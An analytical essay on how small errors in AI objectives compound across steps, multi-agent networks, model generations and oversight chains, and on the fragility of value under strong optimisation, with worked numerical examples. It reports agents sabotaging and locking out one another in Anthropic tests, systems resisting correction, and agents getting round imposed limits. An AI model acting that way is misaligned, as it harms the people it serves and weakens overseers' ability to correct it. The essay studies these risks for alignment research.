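Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe an example of this growth in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it relies on its own previous prediction. With an error rate of 1 per cent, their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps, compared with one if the program always received the correct previous item.

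DAgger, the proposed remedy, lets the program act while the expert labels what it should have done in each situation it reaches. The program then trains on these labels as well as the original recordings, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the program itself gets into, and u is the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards.

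If a good driver can recover from any swerve at a cost of 3, then u is 3. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 3 with DAgger, compared with 100 without it. But if one wrong turn can send the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, the number of steps, which raises DAgger's limit to 100 as well. How fast errors build up therefore depends partly on whether the environment allows recovery.

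Even without such corrections, errors can build up more slowly than quadratically. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed programs that learn only from recordings but are trained with a different measure of error, the logarithmic loss. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the program applies one policy throughout, the guaranteed limit on the program's shortfall from the expert grows only linearly with the length of the task. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall relative to the total reward did not grow with length. Quadratic growth remains possible in the worst case when the expert sometimes chooses at random.

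Language models also copy recorded behaviour during much of their training, and they too read their own earlier output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes their errors compound. Models received a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then one word per turn, and had to give the running total. They needed no plan or outside knowledge. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would take 69 turns to fall below 50 per cent.

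To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the 100th turn wrong. Larger models handled long histories better, but earlier errors still made them less accurate. In the second formula, k rises above 1 because an inherited error makes new ones more likely.

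Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering didn't have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that these models never referred to their earlier answers in their reasoning, which may have protected them. Removing the old answers from the history also helped ordinary models. These errors are arithmetic mistakes, so they count as alignment deviations only in the broad sense that the behaviour differs from what the principal wanted. But the experiment shows that k can depend on how a model was trained and what text it is given.

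Whether errors compound in realistic work is less clear. METR estimates an agent's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, as the first formula assumes. An agent with a one-hour time horizon would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80 per cent of tasks lasting about 20 minutes. After a new analysis by Fergus Hamilton, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Compounding errors would make the failure rate rise as a task continues, so if it does fall, errors are not compounding on these tasks.

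But the overall failure rate can fall over time even if the rate within each task stays constant. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 10 per cent chance in each hour of an easy one. With equal numbers of both, 30 per cent of runs fail in the first hour. Most of the surviving runs are then on easy tasks, so the failure rate drops to 24 per cent in the second hour and 19 per cent in the third. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of the usual shape can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

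Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ. Zhao used them to reanalyse two sets of METR's data. In the earlier set, the results for all five frontier models were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. In the later set, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. For tasks that people had completed while being timed, the results were unclear for all ten frontier models.

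Zhao's conclusions also depend on several assumptions that the data can't verify, including that a long task is the same kind of work as a short one, only more of it. The failure rate would rise if errors compounded, but it would also rise if tasks' difficulty for an agent grew faster than the time they take a person. Running agents on the same task at several lengths could separate these explanations.

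### From one agent to the next

When one agent's output becomes another's input, an error can spread through a group. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue that this feedback can magnify subtle deviations. Agents that repeatedly paraphrase one another may gradually come to mean different things by a key term. An agent may treat a biased instruction in another agent's message as a valid order and pass it on. A biased summary can become a shared belief if many agents reuse it.

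In a network, k depends on both the agents and the connections between them. Suppose each agent that picks up an error passes it to three others, and each of those has a 40 per cent chance of accepting it. Each affected agent then leads to 1.2 new ones on average, so k is 1.2 and the error spreads. If the chance is 30 per cent, k is 0.9 and the error dies out. It also dies out if the chance stays at 40 per cent but each agent passes the error to only two others, because k is then 0.8. When k is close to 1, a small difference in how readily agents accept errors is enough to decide whether an error spreads. With three recipients, raising the chance of acceptance from 32 to 34 per cent moves k from 0.96 to 1.02.

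Bisconti and colleagues say that such failures can happen even when every model is individually aligned. But as with the studies Großmann cites, the cause may be small deviations already present in the agents, since several of these mechanisms begin when an agent distorts a message or accepts something it shouldn't. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiments, but it proposes useful measurements, such as how long an error takes to reach half the agents.

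Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that harmless quirks in individual agents compound into bad results for the whole group. In one of its tests, models differed in how much another agent's errors affected their own accuracy. An agent chose between options such as two travel routes, relying on reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could detect this only by noticing contradictions between the reports. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent, while its more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent.

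Another test followed a conflict over several hours. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same software, each into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others. All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had first won by force.

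These conflicts started because the agents had incompatible instructions and each pursued the task it had been given. The structure of the game therefore caused the problem, while the choice of model largely determined whether the agents' suspicion escalated or subsided. Anthropic notes that greater capability alone didn't make the models more peaceful. Some of the most capable ones were quicker to lock out their rivals.

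Small errors can add up across a group even if no agent inherits one from another. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested access up to 30 times a second. One agent doing this might be only a nuisance, but in one run the group made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. The harm came from many agents having the same quirk at once and depending on the same limited resource, not from the quirk growing in any one agent.

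### From one model generation to the next

Models can also pass errors to their successors by producing training data for them. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure and test when it works in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. For example, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than it did before this training.

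If harmful traits spread in the same way, filtering the training data for suspicious content wouldn't stop them, so developers would lose one of the obvious ways to keep k below 1 between generations.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. In the small open models they tested, it depended on LoRA, a form of training that leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of adjustments. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized set and disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training and 50.4 per cent afterwards. The second figure fell to 12.9 per cent when the researchers left out the standing instructions they had used in training.

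These results weaken the case that subliminal learning dependably passes errors between generations, but they don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies there. The experiments also used teachers with a strong preference rather than a small deviation, and covered only one step from teacher to student. Testing whether an inherited trait grows or fades would take a chain of several generations.

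Models may also supervise their successors. In scalable oversight, a weaker system supervises a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats this as a contest and gives each side a rating like a chess player's. It also covers nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The paper derives the number of levels that gives the chain the best chance of success.

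A made-up example shows why there can be a best number of oversight steps. Suppose the odds of successful oversight are 100 to 1 when the overseer and the system it oversees have the same rating, and fall tenfold for every 400 points the system is ahead. The final system is rated 800 points above the first overseer.

| Levels of oversight | Gap at each level | Chance that every level succeeds |
|---|---|---|
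| 1 | 800 points | 50% |
| 2 | 400 points | 83% |
| 5 | 160 points | 88% |
| 40 | 20 points | 64% |

Extra levels help at first because they narrow each gap, but every level is also another chance to fail. With 40 levels, each level succeeds almost 99 per cent of the time, but the whole chain still fails more than a third of the time. This calculation uses the first compounding formula, which assumes that any single failure makes the whole chain fail. That assumption is more plausible here than in most tasks, because a failure makes an untrustworthy model the next overseer. In practice, people could add independent checks on each new overseer.

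### Correcting errors by voting

Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by adding error correction. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to language models. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that gets 99 per cent of moves right has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

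Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh set of model calls that saw only what they needed for that move. The system kept collecting answers until one was ahead of every other by m votes. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

If each vote has a 99 per cent chance of being correct and an answer needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the system makes a mistake about once in 970,000 moves, which gives it a 34 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99 per cent. The system did solve the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models.

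Sinha and colleagues had less success with majority voting, which only slightly increased the number of steps their models could complete in one turn. A likely reason is that the models voted after many steps, when their answers already contained many different errors. Meyerson and colleagues had their models vote after every move, before an error could affect the next one.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Suppose most copies of the model prefer the same wrong answer on one move in 10,000. The puzzle would then have about 100 such moves, and requiring a larger lead in votes would only make the system more likely to get them wrong. Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce shared mistakes by discarding answers with warning signs such as bad formatting.

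Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for alignment than for a puzzle like the Towers of Hanoi, where each move is either right or wrong, because a principal's wishes may be vague. Agents with the same slightly wrong objective would also all vote for it, and their agreement might make their principal more confident in the result.

### Systems that help to correct themselves

In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Paul Christiano gave a different reason to expect k to be below 1. A corrigible system helps people notice and fix its errors and doesn't resist their changes. Christiano argued that a system that roughly wants what its principal wants will also want to be corrected, because the principal wants that. It would then help to remove its remaining errors and to make its successors corrigible too. He described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction around acceptable outcomes, so developers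 would only need to get a system into the basin, and it would then move closer to what they intended.

In the second formula, k is below 1 inside the basin but may be above 1 outside it. Suppose k is 0.9 while the deviation is below 0.3, and 1.1 above that, where the system resists correction. If each stage adds 0.01, a system that starts at 0.25 drifts down towards 0.1, while one that starts at 0.35 deviates further at each stage. The size of the errors also matters. A system that starts at 0 never gets past 0.29 if each stage adds 0.029, but if each stage adds 0.031, it leaves the basin at stage 33 and doesn't return.

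The argument therefore implies that most small errors are harmless, but a small error could still matter a lot near the edge of the basin. Errors in the willingness to accept correction are the most dangerous, because they raise k. A system that is almost always corrigible could still meet a rare situation that pushes it out of the basin permanently. If the chance of that is one in 10,000 at each stage, only 37 per cent of systems remain in the basin after 10,000 stages. Even inside the basin, a deviation that settles at 0.1 may do harm if the system optimises hard for a slightly wrong objective.

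Correction also requires a principal who is willing and able to give it. In Critch's story about automated companies, boards stop meeting with their AI chief executives because the meetings slow them down. A system that would have accepted correction then no longer gets it, so k rises even though the system hasn't changed. Corrigibility keeps an agent faithful only to its own principal, so Ana's and Ben's agents could both be perfectly corrigible and still defect.

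### Errors that cancel and errors that copies share

The second formula assumes that every stage adds an error in the same direction. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, many cancel. When k is 1, a hundred errors of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 1, but a hundred in random directions typically add up to only about 0.1. The typical total of such random errors grows with the square root of the number of stages. The average error of a group of agents shrinks as the group grows, as long as the agents err independently.

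Copies of one model often don't err independently. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment. In METR's data, repeated runs of the same model on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, according to an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 per cent. Some of that agreement may be due to tasks that are unusually hard or easy for their length.

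Even a moderate correlation limits how much a larger group can help. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ, the typical error of the average of n agents is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

times that of a single agent. For 1,000 independent agents, this is about 3 per cent. With a correlation of 0.25, it is 50 per cent, and no number of additional agents can bring it any lower. This is also why a slight bias shared by every agent can decide which convention a large group adopts.

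AI supervisors don't necessarily solve the problem. Bisconti and colleagues point out that supervisors built on the same kind of model as the agents they monitor can have the same biases. They recommend using more diverse sources of oversight and separating authority between supervisors.

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and many will run on other companies' models. Shared errors also have an advantage, because testing one copy can reveal a fault in all of them. But the test must recreate the situation that triggers the fault, and some of these faults, such as the flood of job requests, do little harm until many agents act at once.

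## What strong optimisation does to a slightly wrong objective

A small error can also cause a large loss in a single stage. An optimiser searches for the option that scores highest on its objective. If the objective is slightly wrong, some options score well only because of the error, and a more thorough search is more likely to find them. The error does not grow during the search, whereas in the recursion for accumulating errors each stage can enlarge it.

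*An even deeper atheism*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses this worry under the name "fragility of value". Value is fragile if extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values tends to produce a world that is worthless, or worse, judged by the right values. The idea comes from a 2009 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that human value has several dimensions and that losing just one could make the future worthless, though not every such loss would. A mind with no sense of boredom, for example, might repeat one excellent experience for ever. A mind that cared about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

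Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that two objectives can agree closely about ordinary options but disagree about the extreme ones that only a powerful optimiser can reach. If the agreement breaks down completely among those extreme options, the one that the wrong objective ranks highest is worth no more, on average, than one picked at random. Researchers call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it still has to be shown when and why the agreement breaks down.

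### The same error in differently shaped objectives

Suppose Ana's agent runs a translation service with a budget of 10 units. It spends *a* on translating more pages and *b* on translating them better, and the value to Ana is a × b. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives a value of 25.

One agent weights quantity at 0.55 and quality at 0.45, when both should be 0.5. Its objective, 0.55 × ln(a) + 0.45 × ln(b), has diminishing returns, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The agent maximises this by picking 5.5 and 4.5, which gives Ana 24.75 instead of 25. With equal weights, it would rank every split exactly as Ana does, because ln(a) + ln(b) is the logarithm of a × b. An error of e in the weight reduces Ana's result by 100e², so an error of 0.05 reduces it by 0.25 and an error of 0.1 reduces it by 1.

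A second agent has the same weights but a linear objective, 0.55a + 0.45b. Each unit spent on quantity adds 0.55 and each unit spent on quality adds 0.45, so the agent spends all 10 on quantity and Ana gets nothing. More accurate weights would hardly help. With 0.501 and 0.499 the agent would still spend everything on quantity, and with equal weights it would be indifferent between all splits. A third agent, whose objective leaves out quality, makes the same choice as the second.

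Objectives of the form 0.55a^s + 0.45b^s fall between those of the first two agents. Returns diminish as quickly as with logarithms when s is close to 0, and don't diminish at all when s is 1.

| s | Quantity, quality | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 5.50, 4.50 | 24.75 |
| 0.5 | 5.99, 4.01 | 24.0 |
| 0.8 | 7.32, 2.68 | 19.6 |
| 0.9 | 8.82, 1.18 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 10, 0 | 0 |

The weights are the same in every row, so the size of that error barely predicts the loss. The loss depends on whether the agent's objective gives it a reason to stop.

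The loss also depends on how far the agent optimises. If the linear agent starts from an even split, moving everything to quantity raises its score only from 5 to 5.5, while the value to Ana falls from 25 to 0. The first unit it moves lowers that value by 1, the second by 3, and the fifth by 9. An agent that stopped at 95 per cent of its highest possible score would leave her with 19.9.

### Leaving something out, and getting the trade-offs wrong

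*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general result about the third agent's mistake. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Improving one attribute eventually takes resources away from another. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because the robot can keep lowering any omitted attribute that is still above that level and use the freed resources to improve an attribute in its objective.

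They point out that this need not be a disaster. In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement sets each at 5, for a total of 20. If the system maximises only revenue plus engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero, the total is about 14.1. Most of the value survives even though the system ignores two of the four attributes, because the total is a sum rather than a product.

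A second theorem shows that every incomplete objective eventually pushes value below any given level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and every sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. A floor on the omitted attribute can therefore limit the loss. In the translation service, a rule that at least 2 units must go to quality would limit the third agent to 8 and 2, and Ana would get 16.

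The linear agent includes everything Ana cares about, so that result doesn't cover it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives like the linear agent's, which rise with every attribute that people value but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In some outcomes, no attribute can improve without another getting worse. They show that if people value any of these outcomes very little, some objective of this kind will lead a strong enough optimiser to it. Every outcome that uses Ana's full budget involves this trade-off, including the one with no quality at all. Their proof assumes that value always rises with each attribute, whereas a × b doesn't rise with one attribute when the other is zero, but the same thing happens with the linear agent.

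An objective can also fail by rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were part of the goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent gets a large reward for reaching its goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the objective also gives a twentieth of that reward for each step spent at an intermediate stage, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever. For instance, if the goal is worth 100 and each full cycle takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns an average of 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate stage earns 5 per step. For the same reason, an agent with a small bonus for keeping Ana's travel options open might never book the trip.

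*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) notes that systems can fail in these ways without deception, just by optimising an incomplete criterion. It proposes describing the intended behaviour with several partial measures, training on some of them and checking whether the system also does well on the rest. A quality check left out of training would quickly expose the agent that puts everything into quantity. The check would help less if the agent behaved well under test because it couldn't yet reach the extreme options.

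### The strength of the optimiser

Cross and colleagues give an example of an objective that is wrong in one case out of four. An agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible combined settings. People value these settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The agent's objective gives the first three settings the same values as people do, but it gives the crash 1.0.

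Their paper also describes an optimiser with adjustable strength, which picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(k × score). At a strength k of 0 it chooses at random, and as k grows it concentrates on the highest score. Applying it to the railway gives these average values for people:

| Strength k | Correct scores | Crash scored at 1.0 | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
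| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |

The error interacts with the agent's strength. Greater strength helps people if the scores are right but harms them if the scores are wrong. More capable agents produced higher welfare on average in the random delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues, but averages can hide cases like this one.

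Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings. If an agent scored just one of them wrongly, it would still agree with people on about 99.9 per cent of them. Someone who tested settings at random would probably miss the error, but a strong optimiser would choose the wrongly scored setting. The share of cases in which two objectives agree is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an agent maximises one of them.

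These proofs show that disastrous objectives exist. Cross and colleagues stress that the proofs don't show how likely training is to produce one, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing which objectives training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues do think the results favour designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of options. If Ana's linear agent picked at random from the top tenth of splits, she would get about 4.7 on average instead of 0, and 16.7 if it picked from the top half.

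### Is value really so fragile?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that small errors are usually so harmful. As Carlsmith notes, she observed that Yudkowsky's examples of "slightly different" values are of a rather specific kind, in which a whole component of value is missing. Grace thinks a system that learns values from examples would make different errors. Somebody describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, but modern image models, which learn from examples, produce faces that mostly look like faces.

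In terms of the translation example, she argues that learned values would be more like the first agent's than the third's. That may be true, but the linear agent also cares about both attributes and still ruins the result. Her reply therefore works only if learned objectives have roughly the right shape as well as the right contents, and keep that shape when the options are unlike those in training.

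Grace's other doubt is about how AI would gain power. The argument for fragility is strongest if an AI system takes over suddenly and then keeps its values permanently. If AI instead becomes a large part of the world's systems while people can still change it, the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a similar condition in their model. The person regularly reviews the robot's work and rewrites its objective to mention the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. Ana would tell the agent to favour whichever of quantity and quality is behind. If the agent starts from an even split and can move only one unit between reviews, the value to her never falls below 24. If it can move five units, the value can fall from 25 to 0 before the next review. The guarantee also requires a robot that doesn't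 waste resources. Without that assumption, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the robot off at once.

### Systems that don't optimise the long run

In a later essay, part of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith grants for the sake of argument that value is fragile, and that very strong optimisation for long-term goals that aren't exactly right would leave a world of almost no value to people. But he denies that developers need to build systems with such goals. He thinks they could instead aim for systems that follow instructions safely, which can tolerate much more error.

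A system with long-term goals ranks outcomes and looks for actions that lead to the best one, while the system Carlsmith has in mind checks whether each action follows its instructions and refuses if it doesn't. Similarly, an agent that rules out lying won't lie now even to avoid telling five lies later. Carlsmith's system may still pursue a distant outcome, but only because somebody instructed it to. Its motives can be strange, as long as it refuses the dangerous options it actually meets. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which can be useful without agreeing with people about every conceivable picture.

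In Ana's case, limits on actions reduce the harm from errors. If the linear agent must spend at least 4 units on quality, it spends 4 on quality and 6 elsewhere, and she gets 24. If somebody mistakenly sets the minimum at 3.5, she still gets 22.75. Without a limit, the small error in the agent's weights left her with nothing.

This protection fails if the agent finds a way around the limit. It might record 4 units as spent on quality while using them to translate more pages. AI researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem, in which a system forbidden one harmful method looks for the most similar method that is still allowed. Carlsmith takes the problem seriously and thinks it is worst when a system has very many routes to power, so he wants to restrict a system's options as well as its motives. He also concedes that customers will want some systems to pursue long-term results,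 and that strange motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict. Relying on smarter-than-human systems of this kind to refuse power seems extremely dangerous to him, though he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky that it might work.

### When a near miss is worse than a wide one

On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that an objective close to human values can be worse than a distant one. A system whose only objective is making paperclips has no particular reason to create minds that suffer, but one whose objective almost matches human values might create a great many minds and get something important about them wrong.

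In his simplest example, which he hopes is unrealistic, a system has a perfect description of human values but a fault reverses the sign, so it minimises those values, and a more accurate description makes the result worse. In a milder example, people ask a system to fill the universe with happy minds, but its slightly mistaken idea of happiness leads it to create minds with severe mental illness. The reversed system would score 0, the lowest possible, on the measure of individual alignment used by Sourbut and colleagues, although the fault might be a single character in a program.

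The railway agent's objective is also only slightly wrong. It agrees with people about three settings out of four, but when it optimises strongly, it causes a crash every time. An agent that knew nothing about human values and chose at random would average 0.5.

Tomasik draws the risk of near misses as a curve. The risk is zero if nobody works on alignment, because no system then aims anywhere near human values, and zero again if the work succeeds perfectly. It peaks somewhere in between, though nobody has measured where. He makes a rough calculation for someone who cares only about preventing suffering. If the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering it could, then giving a system that concern does more harm than good in expectation once the chance of the concern being reversed is even slightly above one in a million. He calls the calculation simplistic, and he isn't sure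 that near misses cause more suffering overall. A system with roughly human values might at least avoid the worst forms of agony, while a system indifferent to those values might simulate suffering minds whenever that was useful.

### Several optimisers

In all these examples, one optimiser controls everything. Carlsmith observes that people don't share exactly the same values either, and that few would be safe with unlimited power over the future. They live together partly because laws, rivals and institutions stop any one person from reshaping the world. He therefore sees the problem as partly about the balance of power.

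Suppose two agents share Ana's budget. Both have linear objectives, but one gives more weight to quantity and the other to quality, so each spends all the units it controls on its favourite. Ana gets the full 25 if each agent controls 5 units, 21 if one controls 7, and 9 if one controls 9. The two errors offset each other only when the budget is split fairly evenly. If both agents favour quantity, as two copies of the same model might, she gets nothing however they divide the budget.

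The outcome also depends on how the agents settle disagreements. Suppose a mediator pools the budget and maximises a weighted sum of the two agents' scores, with 51 per cent of the weight on the agent that favours quantity. The combined objective is 0.501a + 0.499b, which is still linear, so all 10 units go to quantity and the value is 0. If instead each agent can veto any change, the split stays where it started, because any change that raises one agent's score lowers the other's. The value is then 25 from an even split and 16 from a split of 8 and 2. The same two errors can therefore leave Ana with anything from no value to the maximum of 25, depending on the rules and the starting split.

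Offsetting errors also can't supply something that no agent wants. Suppose the translations must also be confidential, so their value is a × b × c, where c is confidentiality. Two agents that ignore c will spend nothing on it and produce nothing of value. Carlsmith makes this point with a world shared by systems that maximise staples and thumb tacks. That world may be more varied than one of paperclips, but people could still be dead. He concludes that good values need enough power behind them to be protected, though not sole control.

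A commenter on his essay objected to the stronger claim that every additional powerful agent with different values makes a person worse off. The commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since new people don't share their exact values and dilute their power. The commenter doubted that it is, but acknowledged that AI systems might be warlike or form a coalition against people.

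Competition can remove the slack that limited the harm from errors. Suppose several translation services compete for customers who notice only the number of pages, so each service must spend a minimum amount on quantity to survive. If the minimum is 5, an agent with diminishing returns and the right weights gives Ana 25, and one with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 gives her 24.75. If the minimum rises to 8, both give her 16, and at 10 both give her 0. As the minimum rises, Ana loses more and the difference between the agents disappears, just as differences in character disappeared under competition.

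The safeguards are also expensive. Carlsmith concedes that an agent that has to obey the law will find it harder to make money than one that doesn't, at least where breaking the law would go unpunished. Regular reviews have a cost too, as in Critch's story about automated companies.

Competition has the opposite effect if customers can judge what matters. Suppose they see both quantity and quality, and a service survives only if the product of the two is at least 24. Every surviving service must then spend between 4 and 6 of its 10 units on quantity. Even the linear agent, which would otherwise spend all 10 on quantity, spends only 6.

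## Experiments that vary more than one factor

Researchers have to change at least two factors and test the combinations to find out whether the effect of an error depends on the rules and the starting point in real AI systems, as it does in Ana's translation service. Willis and colleagues did this with group size and attitudes, and De Marzo and colleagues did it with starting majorities and models. Several other studies from 2026 also vary more than one factor, but those factors don't always correspond exactly to fidelity, structure or starting point.

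### One persona in three layouts

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 in ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with Ana and Ben's payoffs, running each condition 30 times. In the main conditions, two copies of one model played each other with the same prompt.

The prompt included a persona, a short description of the character the agent should play: someone who wants to maximise their long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in their opponent's behaviour, and adapts their strategy. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona in plain sentences, as a bulleted list and as a table. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the sentences but 23.0 per cent with the list, and their average payoff was 1.48 points per round lower with the list. Switching from sentences to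 the list also lowered cooperation by 78 percentage points for Claude and 36 for Gemini, but by only 1 for DeepSeek.

Other changes to the prompt mattered less. When Ye and colleagues described the game in moral terms, with "exploit" in place of "defect", GPT-5.2's cooperation rose by 19.3 percentage points, the largest framing effect on any model. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points and had no statistically significant effect on the other models.

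These effect sizes are only roughly comparable, because the baselines differ. If the moral description added 19.3 points, GPT-5.2 can't have cooperated more than 80.7 per cent of the time under the standard description. But it cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the same plain persona in the other experiment.

The results also don't show that agents matter more than structure. The framing test changed only the wording of the game, while the moves, payoffs and number of rounds stayed the same. The persona formats don't represent different levels of alignment either. Every version tells the agent to maximise its payoff, and it is hard to say which behaviour is more faithful to that instruction. The agents given the plain sentences earned about twice as much for their principals, but the prompt announced that there would be ten rounds, and reasoning backwards from a known last round leads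 to defecting in every round.

The three versions differ slightly in content as well as layout. The list and the table both tell the agent to "stay strategic and competitive", while the sentences mention staying competitive only in passing. This difference may explain why the list and the table each lowered Gemini's cooperation by about 36 points. It can't explain GPT-5.2's behaviour, because that model cooperated almost as much with the table as with the sentences.

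An experiment comparing the effects of game structure and framing would need to vary both the payoffs and the wording. Lorè and Heydari examined the roles of game structure and contextual framing in a 2024 paper, but results from models of that age can't establish how current ones behave.

### When interaction enlarges an effect

Ye and colleagues also measured whether interaction between models makes the effect of a persona larger or smaller. They had each model play four fixed programs: tit for tat, one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that chooses at random. For each program, they calculated how far a change of persona moved the model's cooperation rate, ignoring the direction. The average of these four numbers is the sensitivity against fixed opponents. The amplification measure is then

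A = (sensitivity between two copies) − (sensitivity against fixed opponents)

A positive value means amplification and a negative value means attenuation.

| Model | Fixed opponents, sentences to list | Two copies, sentences to list | A, sentences to list | A, sentences to table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 0.481 | −0.578 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | 0.462 | −0.286 |
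| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | 0.287 | 0.286 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | −0.088 | 0.022 |

Interaction amplified the effect of switching from sentences to a list for three of the four models, but it weakened the effect of switching from sentences to a table for GPT-5.2 and Claude. DeepSeek's value for the table is too small to distinguish from zero. Whether interaction amplifies the effect of a change therefore depends on both the change and the model.

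Simple strategies show how both results can arise. Suppose an agent cooperates until the other side defects, then defects from then on, and a small change makes it defect in the first round as well. The change lowers its cooperation by about 10 percentage points against programs that always cooperate, always defect or choose at random. Against tit for tat, the first defection sets off retaliation, and the agent's cooperation falls from 100 to 10 per cent. The average effect against the four opponents is 30 points. Two copies with the same change defect in every round instead of cooperating in every round, an effect of 100 points. A is therefore 0.70.

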